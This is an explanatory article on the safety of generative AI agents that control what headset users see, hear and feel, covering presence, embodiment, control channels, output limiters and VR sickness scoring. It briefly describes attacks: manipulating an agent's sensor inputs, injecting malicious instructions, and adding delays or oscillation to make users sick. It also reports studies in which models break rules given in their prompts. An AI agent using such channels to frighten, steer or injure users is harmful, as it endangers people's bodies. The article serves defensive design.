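# AI control over the user's body and senses in virtual and mixed reality

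## Headsets, virtual bodies and AI agents

Extended reality (XR) is the umbrella term for virtual, augmented and mixed reality. All three use displays, usually worn on the head, that supply some or all of what a person sees and hears, and sometimes what they feel on their skin. *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (Özkaya, Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner, 2025) traces the idea to 1968, when Ivan Sutherland and his student Bob Sproull built a display that redrew a simple wireframe scene as the wearer's head moved. For most of the time since then, developers decided what a scene would contain before anyone put on the headset.

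A generative agent, by contrast, is an AI system that reads the user's speech, surroundings or body signals and produces scenes, speech or actions during the session. Nobody, including the developer, has seen this content in advance, and the device that delivers it can block the user's perception of the room they are in. How much of a user's perception and movement such a system can safely control depends on how headsets affect people, which psychologists were studying long before language models existed.

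### What each display replaces or adds

Virtual reality (VR) replaces the user's entire view with a computer-generated scene, which often includes an avatar, the virtual body that represents the user. Augmented reality (AR) keeps the real surroundings in view and adds to them, for instance with an arrow on the pavement or a caption under a person who is speaking. Mixed reality (MR) places virtual objects in the user's view of the real room and lets the two interact, so that a virtual ball bounces off a real table and rolls out of sight behind a real sofa. Manufacturers use the terms AR and MR loosely, and a single device can often provide more than one of the three.

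For safety, how the wearer sees the real room matters more than what the device is called. Some glasses have transparent lenses, which let in light from the room whatever the software is doing. Many headsets instead have opaque screens that show live video of the room from cameras on the front, which engineers call passthrough. Software with access to that video can in principle change or remove any part of it.

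### Presence

People in VR duck when a virtual object flies at them, and their hearts beat faster at the edge of a virtual drop, though they know they are standing on a flat floor. *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour* (Slater, 2009) attributes such reactions to two separate illusions. The first is presence, the feeling of being in the displayed place, which Slater calls place illusion. The second is plausibility illusion, the feeling that the displayed events are really happening. Some researchers use "presence" for the two together. Slater claims that people respond realistically when both illusions hold, and neither requires any false belief.

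Place illusion depends mostly on movement. It holds when looking around works as it does in ordinary life, so that turning the head reveals what lies to the side and bending down reveals the underside of a table. According to *Body Ownership Affects the Processing of Sensorimotor Contingencies in Virtual Reality* (Center, Pouke and colleagues, 2025), the brain predicts what each movement will do to the senses, and the illusion lasts while the prediction errors stay small. It breaks if a tracked hand suddenly freezes in mid-air. Picture quality seems to matter little. The paper cites an early experiment in which a virtual pit frightened people even when it was only a black-and-white grid, and better graphics made no measurable difference to their fear.

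Plausibility has other sources. According to the review *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence*, it grows when events respond to what the user does and when they concern the user personally, as when a virtual character speaks to them unprompted. A scripted character can do this to a limited extent, but a language model given the user's speech and position can do it for a whole session. There is therefore reason to expect generative agents to strengthen this illusion, even on modest hardware.

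Measurements of presence need some caution. Most studies use questionnaires after the session, when the illusion has already gone. Center and colleagues describe one comparison in which questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between a VR experience and physical reality. Heart rate and skin conductance can be measured during the session, but they need a strong stimulus to show a response, so they are of little use for calm scenes.

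### Embodiment and the rubber hand

Presence concerns the place. Embodiment concerns the body: it is the experience of a virtual body as one's own. Kilteni, Groten and Slater (2012), in *The Sense of embodiment in virtual reality*, divided it into three components, and most later work follows them:

- **Body ownership** is the feeling that the body one sees is one's own.
- **Sense of agency** is the feeling that one is causing a movement or an utterance oneself.
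- **Self-location** is the feeling of being inside that body. It differs from presence, since a user who watches their avatar from across a virtual room may feel fully present in the room without feeling located in the avatar.

The standard demonstration of ownership is the rubber hand illusion, which needs no computer. A person's real hand is hidden behind a screen while a rubber hand lies in view, and an experimenter strokes both with brushes at the same time. After 10 to 12 seconds, in most cases, the person begins to feel the touch on the rubber hand and to feel that the hand is theirs. According to *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement*, the illusion breaks when the delay between the seen and felt strokes exceeds 300 milliseconds. It also breaks if the rubber hand lies at the wrong angle.

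A version with movement separates ownership from agency. Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement*, had 29 people lie down with the right hand under a cloth and a gloved wooden hand in view beside it. Levers under a small table joined the two index fingers, so that when the hidden finger rose, the wooden one rose with it. In some trials the participant tapped the finger, and in others the participant relaxed and the experimenter pushed the same finger up from below. The researchers could also pull out a pin and move the wooden finger half a second late, or turn the wooden hand to point the wrong way. After 45 seconds of each, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". On average they answered like this:

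| Who moved the real finger | What the wooden hand did | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Moved in time, lying the right way | Yes | Yes |
| Experimenter | Moved in time, lying the right way | Yes, somewhat weaker | No |
| Participant | Moved in time, turned by 180 degrees | No | Yes |
| Either | Moved half a second late | No | No |

In the second row, participants knew that somebody else was moving their finger, yet the wooden hand still felt like part of their body. That feeling of ownership took about 12 seconds to begin, whether or not they moved the finger themselves. *The Onset Time of the Ownership Sensation* (Kalckert and Ehrsson, 2017) reports longer times for a similar set-up with 117 people, but they were again almost the same in both cases, at 22.8 seconds when people moved the finger themselves and 23.2 when the experimenter did. So a user's report that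 an avatar feels like their own body is no evidence that they feel in control of it. An agent that takes over the avatar's arm, or moves the real one by electrical muscle stimulation, could remove the feeling of control while leaving the feeling of ownership largely in place.

The sense of agency is not a reliable measure of actual control, because it can change while control stays the same. *Positive Narrativity Enhances Sense of Agency toward a VR Avatar* (Hamagashira, Azuma and Shimada, 2025) describes an experiment in which 32 people had the body of a golem for three minutes and swatted red balls in front of a virtual mirror. Beforehand, half had heard a story in which the golem defended a village from bandits, and half a story in which it attacked the villagers. Everyone controlled the golem in the same way, but those who had heard the first story reported more agency, with no difference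 in ownership of the body. With only 16 people per group, I would not rely on the size of the effect, but any current language model can easily write a flattering story about an avatar.

These illusions also vary between people. Abdulkarim and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 to 80 percent of people feel the rubber hand illusion vividly. Some psychologists argue that part of the effect is suggestion, and that people who readily produce the experiences they expect also report stronger illusions. Hamagashira and colleagues did not find that link with the full-body avatar, but they had so few participants that they could easily have missed a moderate one.

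### From sensor to model to display and back

A generative agent in a headset works in a loop. Suppose someone in mixed reality looks at a corner of their living room and asks for a reading lamp there.

1. **Sensing.** Microphones pick up the request, while cameras and motion sensors record the room, the position of the head and hands and, on some devices, the direction of gaze.
2. **Interpreting.** Software passes the words, and often a camera image, to an AI model, which may run on a distant server. The model works out that "there" means the corner.
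3. **Generating.** The model produces an output. This could be a spoken reply, a description of a lamp with its size and position, a piece of program code that makes the lamp switch on at a touch, or a command to the device, such as a vibration in the controller.
4. **Rendering.** The headset turns that output into light, sound or touch, and redraws the lamp from the correct angle as the user moves.
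5. **Reacting.** The user walks over, frowns, or steps back because the lamp is too bright. The sensors record this too, and the loop starts again.

The third step often takes the form of structured text. In *LLMER* (2025), for example, a language model writes JSON, a standard format of labelled values, and the software builds an interactive XR world from it. Özkaya and colleagues reviewed 62 studies and found language models also being used to voice characters, write plots, adjust a game to the player, and act as a "game master" controlling the scene. They included studies of games outside VR because too few dealt with language models in VR games alone.

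*Evil Vizier* (2025), a study of XR systems with built-in language models, distinguishes reactive systems, which call the model when the user asks for something, from proactive systems, which call it in the background at intervals or whenever a new object comes into view. Proactive systems always send sensor data such as camera images, and it is hard to know when they do. A user who agreed to ask an assistant questions may not have agreed to this background sharing.

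The loop also runs at two speeds. Pico, the headset maker owned by ByteDance, says its newest headset has a total delay of 10 milliseconds (辛, *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，构建虚实融合的智能空间体验*, 2026). A large language model takes far longer than that to compose an answer, so it cannot draw each frame or respond to each turn of the head. It sends content and instructions to faster conventional software, which carries them out. Any protection that has to act within a single movement belongs in that faster software.

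A system can also measure the user's body signals and feed them back to the user, which has its own effects. In *Breathe with Me* (Wald, Maimon and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a game controller to operate a small robot arm that also rose and sank slightly, by at most six degrees at the shoulder joint and four at the elbow. When this motion followed their own breathing, measured by a chest sensor, they felt more ownership of the arm than when it followed recordings of other people's breathing, and most preferred it.

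### How this differs from a chatbot on a screen

A chatbot's words appear on a screen, and the user can still see the room around it. In VR, the agent's output can fill the user's entire view, leaving no real surroundings visible to check it against. Glasses with transparent lenses are much closer to a screen in this respect because the real room stays visible.

The user's body can also react before the user has time to think. People can consider whether to take a threatening sentence seriously, but they flinch automatically when an object rushes at their face. This is harmless in a chair but could cause a fall near a staircase. Having a virtual body seems to make such reactions stronger. Center and colleagues describe an experiment with live 360-degree video in which people who had a tracked virtual body, and found it realistic enough, reacted more to things approaching the camera than people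 without one.

People usually avoid an unpleasant picture by looking away. In VR, turning the head shows another part of the same scene, and this smooth response sustains place illusion. If the software fixes an object to the direction of the head, the object stays in front of the user wherever they turn. Closing the eyes blocks the images but not the sound or touch. Taking the headset off ends the whole experience, but it takes time, and a user who is panicking or has limited use of their hands may not manage it quickly.

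Most of this is equally true of an ordinary VR game, and a hand-built cliff is as frightening as a generated one. But the agent can also detect the user's reaction and choose the next event in response, in a scene that no one has tested.

### What people can buy in December 2026

Equipment that covers a good part of this loop is now on general sale. The Pico Space Pro, a mixed-reality headset with a separate computing unit, went on sale in China on 2 December 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance's PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026) gives the introductory price as 13,499 yuan (about $2,000), and Hayden (2026), in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year*, expects it in other countries in 2027. The headset has twelve cameras and a depth sensor, and tracks the eyes, the hands and the shape of the room as the user moves. DoNews' *PICO 发布全新 MR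 旗舰产品 PICO Space Pro，构建全新空间智能体验* describes an AI assistant that answers questions about whatever the wearer is looking at and an AI model that generates 180-degree three-dimensional video.

Snap began shipping Specs, its AR glasses with the computer inside the frame, on 3 December. They cost $2,195 (Bell, 2026, *Snap's slimmed down AR Specs go on sale later this year*), and Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) lists AI assistance first among their purposes. Few people have a pair yet. A limited number are on sale at a shop in Los Angeles, but new online orders will not arrive until 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Snap starts deliveries of Specs smart glasses*. The glasses can run AR continuously for nearly an hour per charge (GeekRadar, 2026, *Snap SPECS start shipping. Continuous AR lasts about an hour*). For now the battery limits exposure more strictly than any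 safety rule, but designers can't rely on that limit because the next model will presumably last longer.

Xreal's Aura, a pair of wired glasses running Google's Android XR system, launched on 28 October (Diaz, *Xreal's Aura XR glasses launch with a surprise price drop*, 2026). Lighter Android XR glasses from the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, made with Samsung and Google, follow on 10 December. Their built-in cameras and speakers, described in Hayden's *Android XR Glasses from Warby Parker & Gentle Monster Coming Dec. 10th* (2026), are enough for an agent to see what the wearer sees and talk to them about it. Meta has announced 100-gram VR glasses that rely on a wired unit for computing power, and Heaney's *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (2026) gives their shipping date as spring 2027.

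The more intrusive forms of control are still confined to the laboratory. AI-driven muscle stimulation exists only in prototypes. *Evil Vizier* cited research systems such as XR-Objects in 2025 as examples of agents that watch the scene and intervene without being asked. Such agents seem much closer to reaching consumers than muscle stimulation does, because glasses with a camera, a speaker and an assistant already have the necessary hardware.

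## List what the agent can change and where its limits are enforced

Anyone designing or judging such a system needs to start with a list of its control channels, which are the ways the agent can change what the user sees, hears, feels or does. The list should be based on the commands the device accepts, which may go well beyond the features its designers intended. If the designers want the agent only to talk, but the software also lets it run the motors in a vibrating vest, the vest belongs on the list.

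Seven channels cover most of what current headsets and laboratory prototypes can do:

- **Viewpoint.** The agent moves or turns the virtual camera, or slightly alters how the user's own steps appear, so that they walk a different path from the one they see.
- **Avatar.** It changes the virtual body's appearance, moves its limbs or speaks with its voice.
- **Objects.** It adds, alters or hides things in the scene. With passthrough video, those things can include the user's own furniture.
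- **Sound.** It plays speech, music or noises, often from a chosen point in space.
- **Touch.** It sends vibration, pressure or heat through controllers, gloves or a vest.
- **Muscle stimulation.** Current through skin electrodes makes a muscle contract without the person willing it.
- **Balance stimulation.** A weak current behind the ears changes the signals from the balance organs, and the body reacts to a head movement that never happened.

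### How the agent reaches each channel

A channel's risk depends partly on what lies between it and the model. *Evil Vizier* drew on more than 95 papers and sorted 25 XR systems that include language models by their inputs, architecture, trigger and outputs.

Some inputs describe the surroundings, such as camera images and location, and others describe the user, such as tone of voice, recent movements and gaze. An attacker can change what the agent does by altering what any of its sensors pick up. Inputs about the user carry a further risk because they let the agent time its output to the user's reactions. Leaving out an input therefore limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent that doesn't receive the user's heart rate cannot keep building tension until the heart races.

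Fifteen of the 25 systems chain several models together. For example, one model describes the scene and another writes code for it. A mistake at any stage passes to the next, and a check in the middle of the chain misses whatever goes wrong after it. The most important check is therefore the last one, just before the output reaches the device.

The trigger determines when the model runs. Seven of the systems are proactive, meaning they run without waiting for a request. Proactive systems give an attacker more opportunities, but reactive ones often signal publicly that a request is under way, which makes an attack easier to time. Proactive output can also arrive while the user is looking elsewhere.

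Fifteen systems produce sound or visual overlays, and ten write program code. Writing code gives an agent a much longer list of possible actions, because the program can do whatever the game engine permits, including deleting other objects or reading the motion sensors. A designer can keep the list short by limiting the agent to a fixed set of commands. *Evil Vizier* did not evaluate touch or body signals, so evidence about them has to come from experiments on people.

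### Four questions for every channel

Once the list exists, the same four questions apply to each entry:

1. Who starts the action, the user or the agent?
2. Can the user notice it?
3. Can the user resist it?
4. Does the effect end when the output stops?

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. The conceptual paper covers agents that try to change a person's state, for instance by reminding, coaching or protecting them. It distinguishes these actions by target, intensity, reversibility and the authority they require, and includes staying silent and asking for confirmation among the agent's options. The four questions let a tester check much of this on a device.

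People can notice an effect on their body without being able to stop it, as an experiment on balance stimulation shows. Héroux, Law and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-Modal Calibration of Vestibular Afference for Human Balance*, had eight adults stand on a foam pad with their eyes shut. A helmet sensor measured how fast the head was rotating, and a current proportional to that speed, applied behind the ears, made the balance organs signal a faster or slower movement than the real one. Sway rose about fourfold. All eight noticed at once that they were unsteady, but they could not stop it.

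The participants then spent four minutes with their eyes open, looking around and throwing and catching a ball while the current continued. When they shut their eyes again, their sway was back to normal. But the practice made no difference if the current during those four minutes followed a recording unrelated to their own head movements. Héroux and colleagues concluded that the nervous system has no immediate way to ignore such a signal.

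On the fourth question, the recording of a typical participant shows sway rising again when the current stopped, as if the true balance signal had become the wrong one. Eight people are too few to establish how large or common this after-effect is, but it is reason enough not to assume that switching off is safe on every channel. A user of balance stimulation should be sitting or have something to hold when it ends.

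### An invented example: the ghost story

In this invented example, a user stands in a cleared part of their living room, wearing a VR headset and a haptic vest with vibration motors and a heart-rate sensor. An agent scripts the events in a haunted house as the user walks through it. It voices the ghosts and picks the next event based on what the user says, where they look and how fast their heart beats. It calls the model whenever the user speaks, and every few seconds in between, so it is both reactive and proactive. The agent is in effect one of the "game masters" that Özkaya and colleagues reviewed, with the addition of the haptic vest.

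Its inventory might look like this. The answers are a designer's first estimates, to be checked with real users.

| Channel | What the agent can request | Who starts it? | Can the user notice? | Can the user resist? | Does it end with the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Tilt a corridor, or carry the user along it | Agent | Large movements, yes; small ones perhaps not | By shutting their eyes or removing the headset | The motion does; nausea may last |
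| Avatar | Make the user's hands look old, or move one of them | Agent | Usually | The real hand stays free, but the virtual one may not obey | The image does; unease may last |
| Objects added | A figure in a doorway | Agent, or user by opening the door | Yes, if it is in view | By looking away, unless it is fixed to the head | The image does; fright may last |
| Objects hidden | Remove a virtual railing, or the line marking the edge of the cleared floor | Agent | Often not | No, if they have not noticed | Yes, but a fall has lasting effects |
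| Sound | A whisper behind the left ear | Agent, or user by speaking to a ghost | Yes, unless it is very faint | By removing the headphones | The sound does; fright may last |
| Touch | A vibration like a hand on the back | Agent | Yes | By taking off the vest, which is slow | The vibration does; fright may last |
| Muscle stimulation | Nothing: no electrodes | – | – | – | – |
| Balance stimulation | Nothing: no electrodes | – | – | – | – |

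Adding and hiding objects have separate rows because their answers differ so much, even though a game engine may use one visibility command for both. The agent should have no access to the line that marks the edge of the cleared floor. The two empty rows are worth keeping because somebody may later connect a new accessory and have to fill them in.

A table with one row per channel can miss the combined effect of several channels. A whisper, a touch on the back and a figure in the doorway may each be mild, but together they could make someone leap backwards into a bookcase. *Challenges and New Directions in Augmented Reality, Computer Security, and Neuroscience* (2018) points out that harmful output can come not only from a malicious application but also from a bug or from two applications that interact in a way neither developer expected.

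### Why an instruction in the prompt is a weak bound

The easiest way to limit the agent is to write the limits into its prompt, the text the model receives before the session. An instruction such as "Never bring a figure within arm's length of the user" makes a violation less likely but cannot rule one out, because the model processes the instruction along with everything else in the session and can still produce any output it could produce without it.

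A model may break a rule that it can still state. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then continued the conversation for up to twelve turns without mentioning it again. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule correctly when asked. An agent's assurance that it remembers a user's limits is therefore poor evidence that it will keep to them. One model both obeyed the rule and answered the request every time, while the worst did both 62.4% of the time. The average success rate hardly changed between the third turn and the twelfth.

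Most safety rules are prohibitions, and models may become more likely to break these than requirements as a conversation grows longer. In Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, models worked through a scripted software fault under eight formatting rules. One of them, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included a required incident number every time. Failures rose with the amount of text the model had to process, while the number of turns mattered little. An agent that receives a new description of the room every few seconds would accumulate text quickly. Repeating the rules at intervals restored compliance. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, was almost unaffected. It remains untested whether compliance with a ban on frightening someone declines in the same way.

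Models also have trouble with rules that change during a session. When *SEQUOR* (2026) added or replaced rules at arbitrary points in a conversation, performance fell by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last. *StateWise* (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which followed 89% of the active rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth, and sometimes still followed rules that the user had withdrawn. It did worse when asked to write out the current rules before each answer, and its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time. Larger models presumably do better, but if a user of the ghost story says "no more spiders" halfway through, the designer should still have ordinary software store that request rather than rely on the model to remember it.

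*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to a device under an agent's control. It reports tests of agents that act through software commands, including a voice assistant that operates functions in a car. With the rules only in the prompt, the car assistant broke at least one checkable rule in 21% of 100 tasks. Across all the tests, the figure ranged from 20% to 78% and was highest with simulated users who tried to provoke violations. On airline bookings, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%. Today's models are stronger still and probably break fewer rules, but a designer would still have to measure how many.

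### A limiter between the model and the device

A limiter is fixed software or hardware that sits between the agent and the device and blocks outputs beyond set bounds. The model can only make requests. In the ghost story, it might request a vibration of a certain strength and duration, and the limiter would compare both values with stored maximums before anything reached the vest. The model's reasoning for a stronger vibration makes no difference, however persuasive, because the limiter checks only those two values.

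Hong and colleagues added checks of this kind to their agents. Violations of the rules they had encoded fell to zero because the checks refused every command that broke them. More surprisingly, the car assistant completed 72% of its tasks, up from 59%. Each refused command came back with an explanation, and the agent could try something else. A limiter in a headset could also explain its refusals, so that the agent writes a different scene instead of repeating the forbidden one.

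*Securing Augmented Reality Output* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2017) describes how to set and enforce such limits for AR displays. Its prototype, Arya, puts a module in the operating system between applications and the screen. Each policy pairs a condition with an action, such as making a virtual object nearly transparent if it covers a real person. The paper's ten policies include rules against virtual objects moving abruptly, staying fixed to the user's head or covering exit signs.

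Two of Arya's design decisions carry over to generative agents. First, Arya checks some conditions on every frame, because a violation can arise without any new command. In the ghost story, for example, the agent may place a figure at a permitted distance and the user may then walk towards it. Second, Arya's policies can only make output less intrusive, by making objects smaller, slower or more transparent, or removing them. If one policy allows an opacity of 50% and another 30%, the object gets 30%. A faulty policy can therefore spoil an application but cannot make its output more intrusive. In the same way, a user's own settings could tighten the manufacturer's limits but not loosen them.

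Lebeck and colleagues tested Arya in simulated scenes, without input from real sensors. On a real headset, software must recognise the exit sign before a limiter can keep virtual objects from covering it. Arya also handles only what the user sees. Its principle that showing less is safer holds only if the user can see the real room behind the virtual objects. If a limiter deletes everything in a VR scene, the user is left in an empty virtual space and still cannot see the coffee table.

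A limiter for VR needs to bring back the real room, and at least one headset on sale does so. According to Apple's guide to the Vision Pro, the headset sets a boundary around the user during fully immersive experiences, and the scene gradually fades to show their surroundings as they move beyond it. The view also clears if they move faster than a brisk walk. Neither protection requires the headset to interpret the scene. Users cannot adjust either limit, but they can bring up the real room at any time by double-clicking a dial on the headset.

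The limiter is better placed in the operating system or the accessory than in the application, where a bug or an attacker may bypass it. A circuit in the vest that cannot deliver more than a certain power will limit the output even if all the software fails. *From Prompt to Service* (2026) describes a gateway that routes requests between a virtual world and several generative AI services and validates the replies. The gateway is a convenient place for checks, but it relies on a small language model, so fixed limits should still come after it. Putting a second model in charge of safety does not replace fixed limits either. In *Evil Vizier*, GPT-5 caught six of 14 malicious instructions when asked to look for problems in them and the code they produced.

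### What a limiter cannot assess

A limiter cannot detect harm that comes from what a scene means to the user. Suppose the ghost speaks quietly from three metres away, the vest is still, and nothing in the scene moves, but the ghost has taken on the manner of the user's dead father, whom the user mentioned ten minutes earlier. Every value the limiter checks is within bounds. Arya has the same limitation by design. It controls when and where content appears, and does not distinguish a virtual animal from a virtual rock.

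The share of rules that fixed checks can enforce depends on the application. Hong and colleagues judged that such checks could enforce 74% of the rules they examined, including 17 of 18 for the car assistant but only 34 of 57 for an assistant handling medical records. The remaining rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a procedure, and common sense. A ghost story depends heavily on tone and common sense, so its share is probably close to the medical assistant's, or lower.

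Designers can sometimes replace a rule about meaning with a cruder one that software can check. For example, "Do not imitate the user's relatives" could become "use only these twelve characters and these twelve recorded voices". The limiter can enforce the second rule exactly, but it makes the story less inventive, and a ghost with an approved voice could still say something only the user's father would have said. To reduce the remaining risk, designers need a well-chosen model, a second model to review scenes, and testing with people, and someone has to measure how much these help.

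### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers run 300 sessions of the ghost story and no ghost ever imitates a relative. If the true rate of violations is *p* per session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

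The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean sessions, *p* could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 violations in 100,000 sessions. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. A single violation among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

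Independent sessions are hard to get. Ten testers who each play 30 times will tend to say similar things to the ghosts, so their 300 sessions provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would. The sessions must also resemble real use. If the model follows prohibitions less reliably as text accumulates, as several of the models Gamage tested did, five-minute trials reveal little about an hour of play. After an update to the model, the old sessions are weak evidence about the new version.

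The limiter is much easier to test. It takes only a few numbers as input, so engineers can test it across their full range, including values no sensible agent would request. They have to test everything the limiter cannot assess by sampling sessions. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 sessions without a failure. Hong and colleagues used a language model to play the user, and paid about $80 for a run of 50 to 300 tasks. At that price per task, 300,000 simulated sessions would cost between $80,000 and $480,000, and long sessions in a headset would presumably cost more. A large company could afford this, but simulated users have no bodies, so the tests cannot show whether a real user would step back into a bookcase.

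## Limit how the agent moves the viewpoint and steers walking

An agent that controls the viewpoint can harm a user in two ways. If it moves the picture while the user stands still, the user may feel nauseous, which they will notice. If it slightly alters the picture while the user walks, it may steer them somewhere other than where they think they are in the real room, and they may not notice until they hit a wall.

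### Why camera motion makes people ill

VR sickness is the nausea, eye strain and disorientation that a headset can cause, chiefly when the motion a user sees doesn't match the motion they feel. This mismatch, called sensory conflict, is the most widely held explanation for the sickness. When the ghost-story agent carries a user down a corridor, the walls move past as they would on a real walk, but the inner ear's balance organs detect no movement. The moving image can also produce vection, the illusion of moving oneself, which many people have felt on a stationary train as the one alongside pulls out.

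The psychologists Gary Riccio and Thomas Stoffregen proposed a rival theory in 1991. They argued that people become ill when their posture stays unstable for some time, so changes in sway should come before nausea. A moving scene could cause this instability by prompting the body to correct a sway that never happened. Under either theory, designers have reason to avoid moving the picture when the user's body did not set it in motion. The posture theory adds a reason to seat the user before a ride.

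A steady glide tends to cause less sensory conflict than repeated starts, stops and turns, because the inner ear responds to changes in speed rather than to speed itself. *Simulator Sickness Questionnaire* (Kennedy, Lane and colleagues, 1993) lists slow oscillation at about 0.2 hertz, or one sway every five seconds, among the possible causes of sickness, along with flicker, distorted images and cues that arrive out of step. An attacker can add such delays on purpose. The paper also describes an illusion in which someone who tilts their head while the scene rotates around them feels a tilt that does not match the real one. A ghost story set in a rocking ship's cabin could easily combine slow oscillation with this illusion by using whispers from under the floorboards to make the user tilt their head.

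### How to score the symptoms

Most VR researchers measure sickness with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire (SSQ), which Kennedy and colleagues developed from more than 1,100 symptom reports collected at ten US Navy flight simulators. After a session, the user rates 16 symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Five of the symptoms each count towards two subscales.

| Subscale | Symptoms | Multiply the sum by |
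|---|---|---|
| Nausea (N) | General discomfort, increased salivation, sweating, nausea, difficulty concentrating, stomach awareness, burping | 9.54 |
| Oculomotor (O) | General discomfort, fatigue, headache, eyestrain, difficulty focusing, difficulty concentrating, blurred vision | 7.58 |
| Disorientation (D) | Difficulty focusing, nausea, fullness of head, blurred vision, dizziness with eyes open, dizziness with eyes closed, vertigo | 13.92 |

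The total score uses the three sums before multiplication:

Total = (N sum + O sum + D sum) × 3.74

The multipliers have no medical meaning. Kennedy and colleagues chose them so that every scale would have the same spread in the Navy sample.

A user might leave the ghost story with slight general discomfort, sweating, nausea and difficulty focusing, and moderate eyestrain. The sums are 3 for nausea, 4 for oculomotor symptoms and 2 for disorientation, which give subscale scores of 28.6, 30.3 and 27.8. The total score is 9 × 3.74, or about 34.

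Researchers often get this calculation wrong. The 1993 paper left out the brackets, so anyone who follows it literally multiplies only the disorientation sum by 3.74 and gets 14.5 for this user. *On the Usage of the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire for Virtual Reality* (Bimberg, Weissker and Kulik, 2020) restores the brackets and reports that some papers multiply the three already weighted subscale scores by 3.74. That would give our user about 325, although the highest possible total is 235.62. A designer comparing a new system with published scores should first check how each paper calculated them.

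It is also hard to say what counts as a high score. Bimberg and colleagues describe bands derived from military pilots, in which a total below 5 is negligible, 10 to 15 is significant and above 20 indicates a bad simulator. By that standard, four slight symptoms and one moderate one are enough to class the ghost story as a bad simulator. But pilots may be less susceptible than other people, and college students in one VR study averaged above 20 on every subscale. The bands are therefore too strict to use as a pass mark for consumer headsets.

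Some people arrive with headaches or tired eyes, which also complicates measurement. Kennedy and colleagues excluded anyone who felt unwell and scored only the symptoms after the session, because differences between two scores are less reliable. *The simulator sickness questionnaire, and the erroneous zero baseline assumption* (2022) disputes the assumption that everyone else starts without symptoms. Bimberg and colleagues recommend asking about symptoms both before and after, though they acknowledge that the earlier questions can make people report more symptoms later. For an agent, it is probably most informative to compare the same scene with and without agent-started motion, with half the testers seeing each version first.

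Newer questionnaires are shorter. *Usability, User Experience, and Acceptability of the Trail Making Test* (2026) used the CSQ-VR, which has six questions, two each on nausea, balance and the eyes. The researchers preferred it because it was designed for headsets and had proved more sensitive than the SSQ to the drop in performance that sickness causes. The VRSQ, another short questionnaire, is a poor choice for a system that moves the viewpoint, because the version in *Effects of virtual reality exposure on postural control* covers nine symptoms but not nausea.

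### How many people get sick

Published rates of VR sickness range from about one user in twenty to well over half, partly because researchers count different things. *Factors Influencing Virtual Reality Sickness in Emergency Simulation Training* found VR sickness in 57.3% of 75 participants and severe symptoms in 16%. But their average total score on the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire (SSQ) was only 9, compared with a pooled average of 28 in earlier VR studies.

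Dropout rates are lower. *Effectiveness and Adverse Effects of Immersive Technologies Used for Rehabilitation* cites a review of 46 experiments in which an average of 15.6% of participants dropped out because of VR sickness. *The Use of Virtual Reality for Pain and Anxiety Reduction* gives a range of 5 to 20% for adults in clinical use, depending on the content and the length of exposure. In all these scenes, designers had set the camera movements in advance. An agent that invents new movements could lead to higher or lower rates, and a designer cannot assume that a rate from a calm clinical scene applies to a haunted house.

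People vary a great deal in how easily virtual motion makes them sick. The review of pain and anxiety treatment recommends short, seated sessions with little motion for older adults, who are more prone to imbalance and nausea. It is also worth asking users about past travel sickness. The trail-making study used a short questionnaire on how often cars, boats, swings and other motion had made participants ill in childhood and in the past ten years.

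Many people get less sick with repeated exposure. Kennedy and colleagues followed 3,691 sessions in two helicopter simulators. A quarter of pilots had sickness scores above 15 on their first flight, but most of the sickness had gone after four flights. Scores were lowest with two to five days between flights. They were higher when pilots flew again on the same day or the next, possibly because symptoms carried over. These pilots returned to the same simulator each time, so users may have less opportunity to adapt to an agent that moves the camera differently in every session.

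Possible after-effects are a reason to consider what the user will do after a session. *Do Not Immerse and Drive?* (2025) examined prolonged effects on stress and mental performance, and the researchers kept asking about symptoms for up to 90 minutes. A questionnaire given only when the headset comes off can't show how long symptoms last or whether new ones develop later.

### What the usual remedies cost

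*User Safety in AR/VR*, a report from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists the common remedies: settings for the speed and angle of camera turns, a narrower view during movement, and teleporting instead of gliding.

Teleporting moves the user to a new spot in a single jump, so no scenery streams past. However, users see nothing of the route and can lose track of where they are. Teleporting also does not remove all symptoms. In *Exploring the Effects of Olfactory Cues and Ventilation on Teleportation-based Navigation* (2026), nausea rose slightly in three of five teleporting conditions and eye discomfort in four. Ventilation seemed to help. When scents accompanied the scene, nausea rose by about one point without ventilation and by only 0.1 with it.

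A vignette narrows the view by darkening the edges of the picture while the camera moves. This hides the part of the scene that streams past fastest, but it can also hide a clue in the story or, with passthrough video, the corner of a real table. A vignette in mixed reality should therefore darken only the virtual objects.

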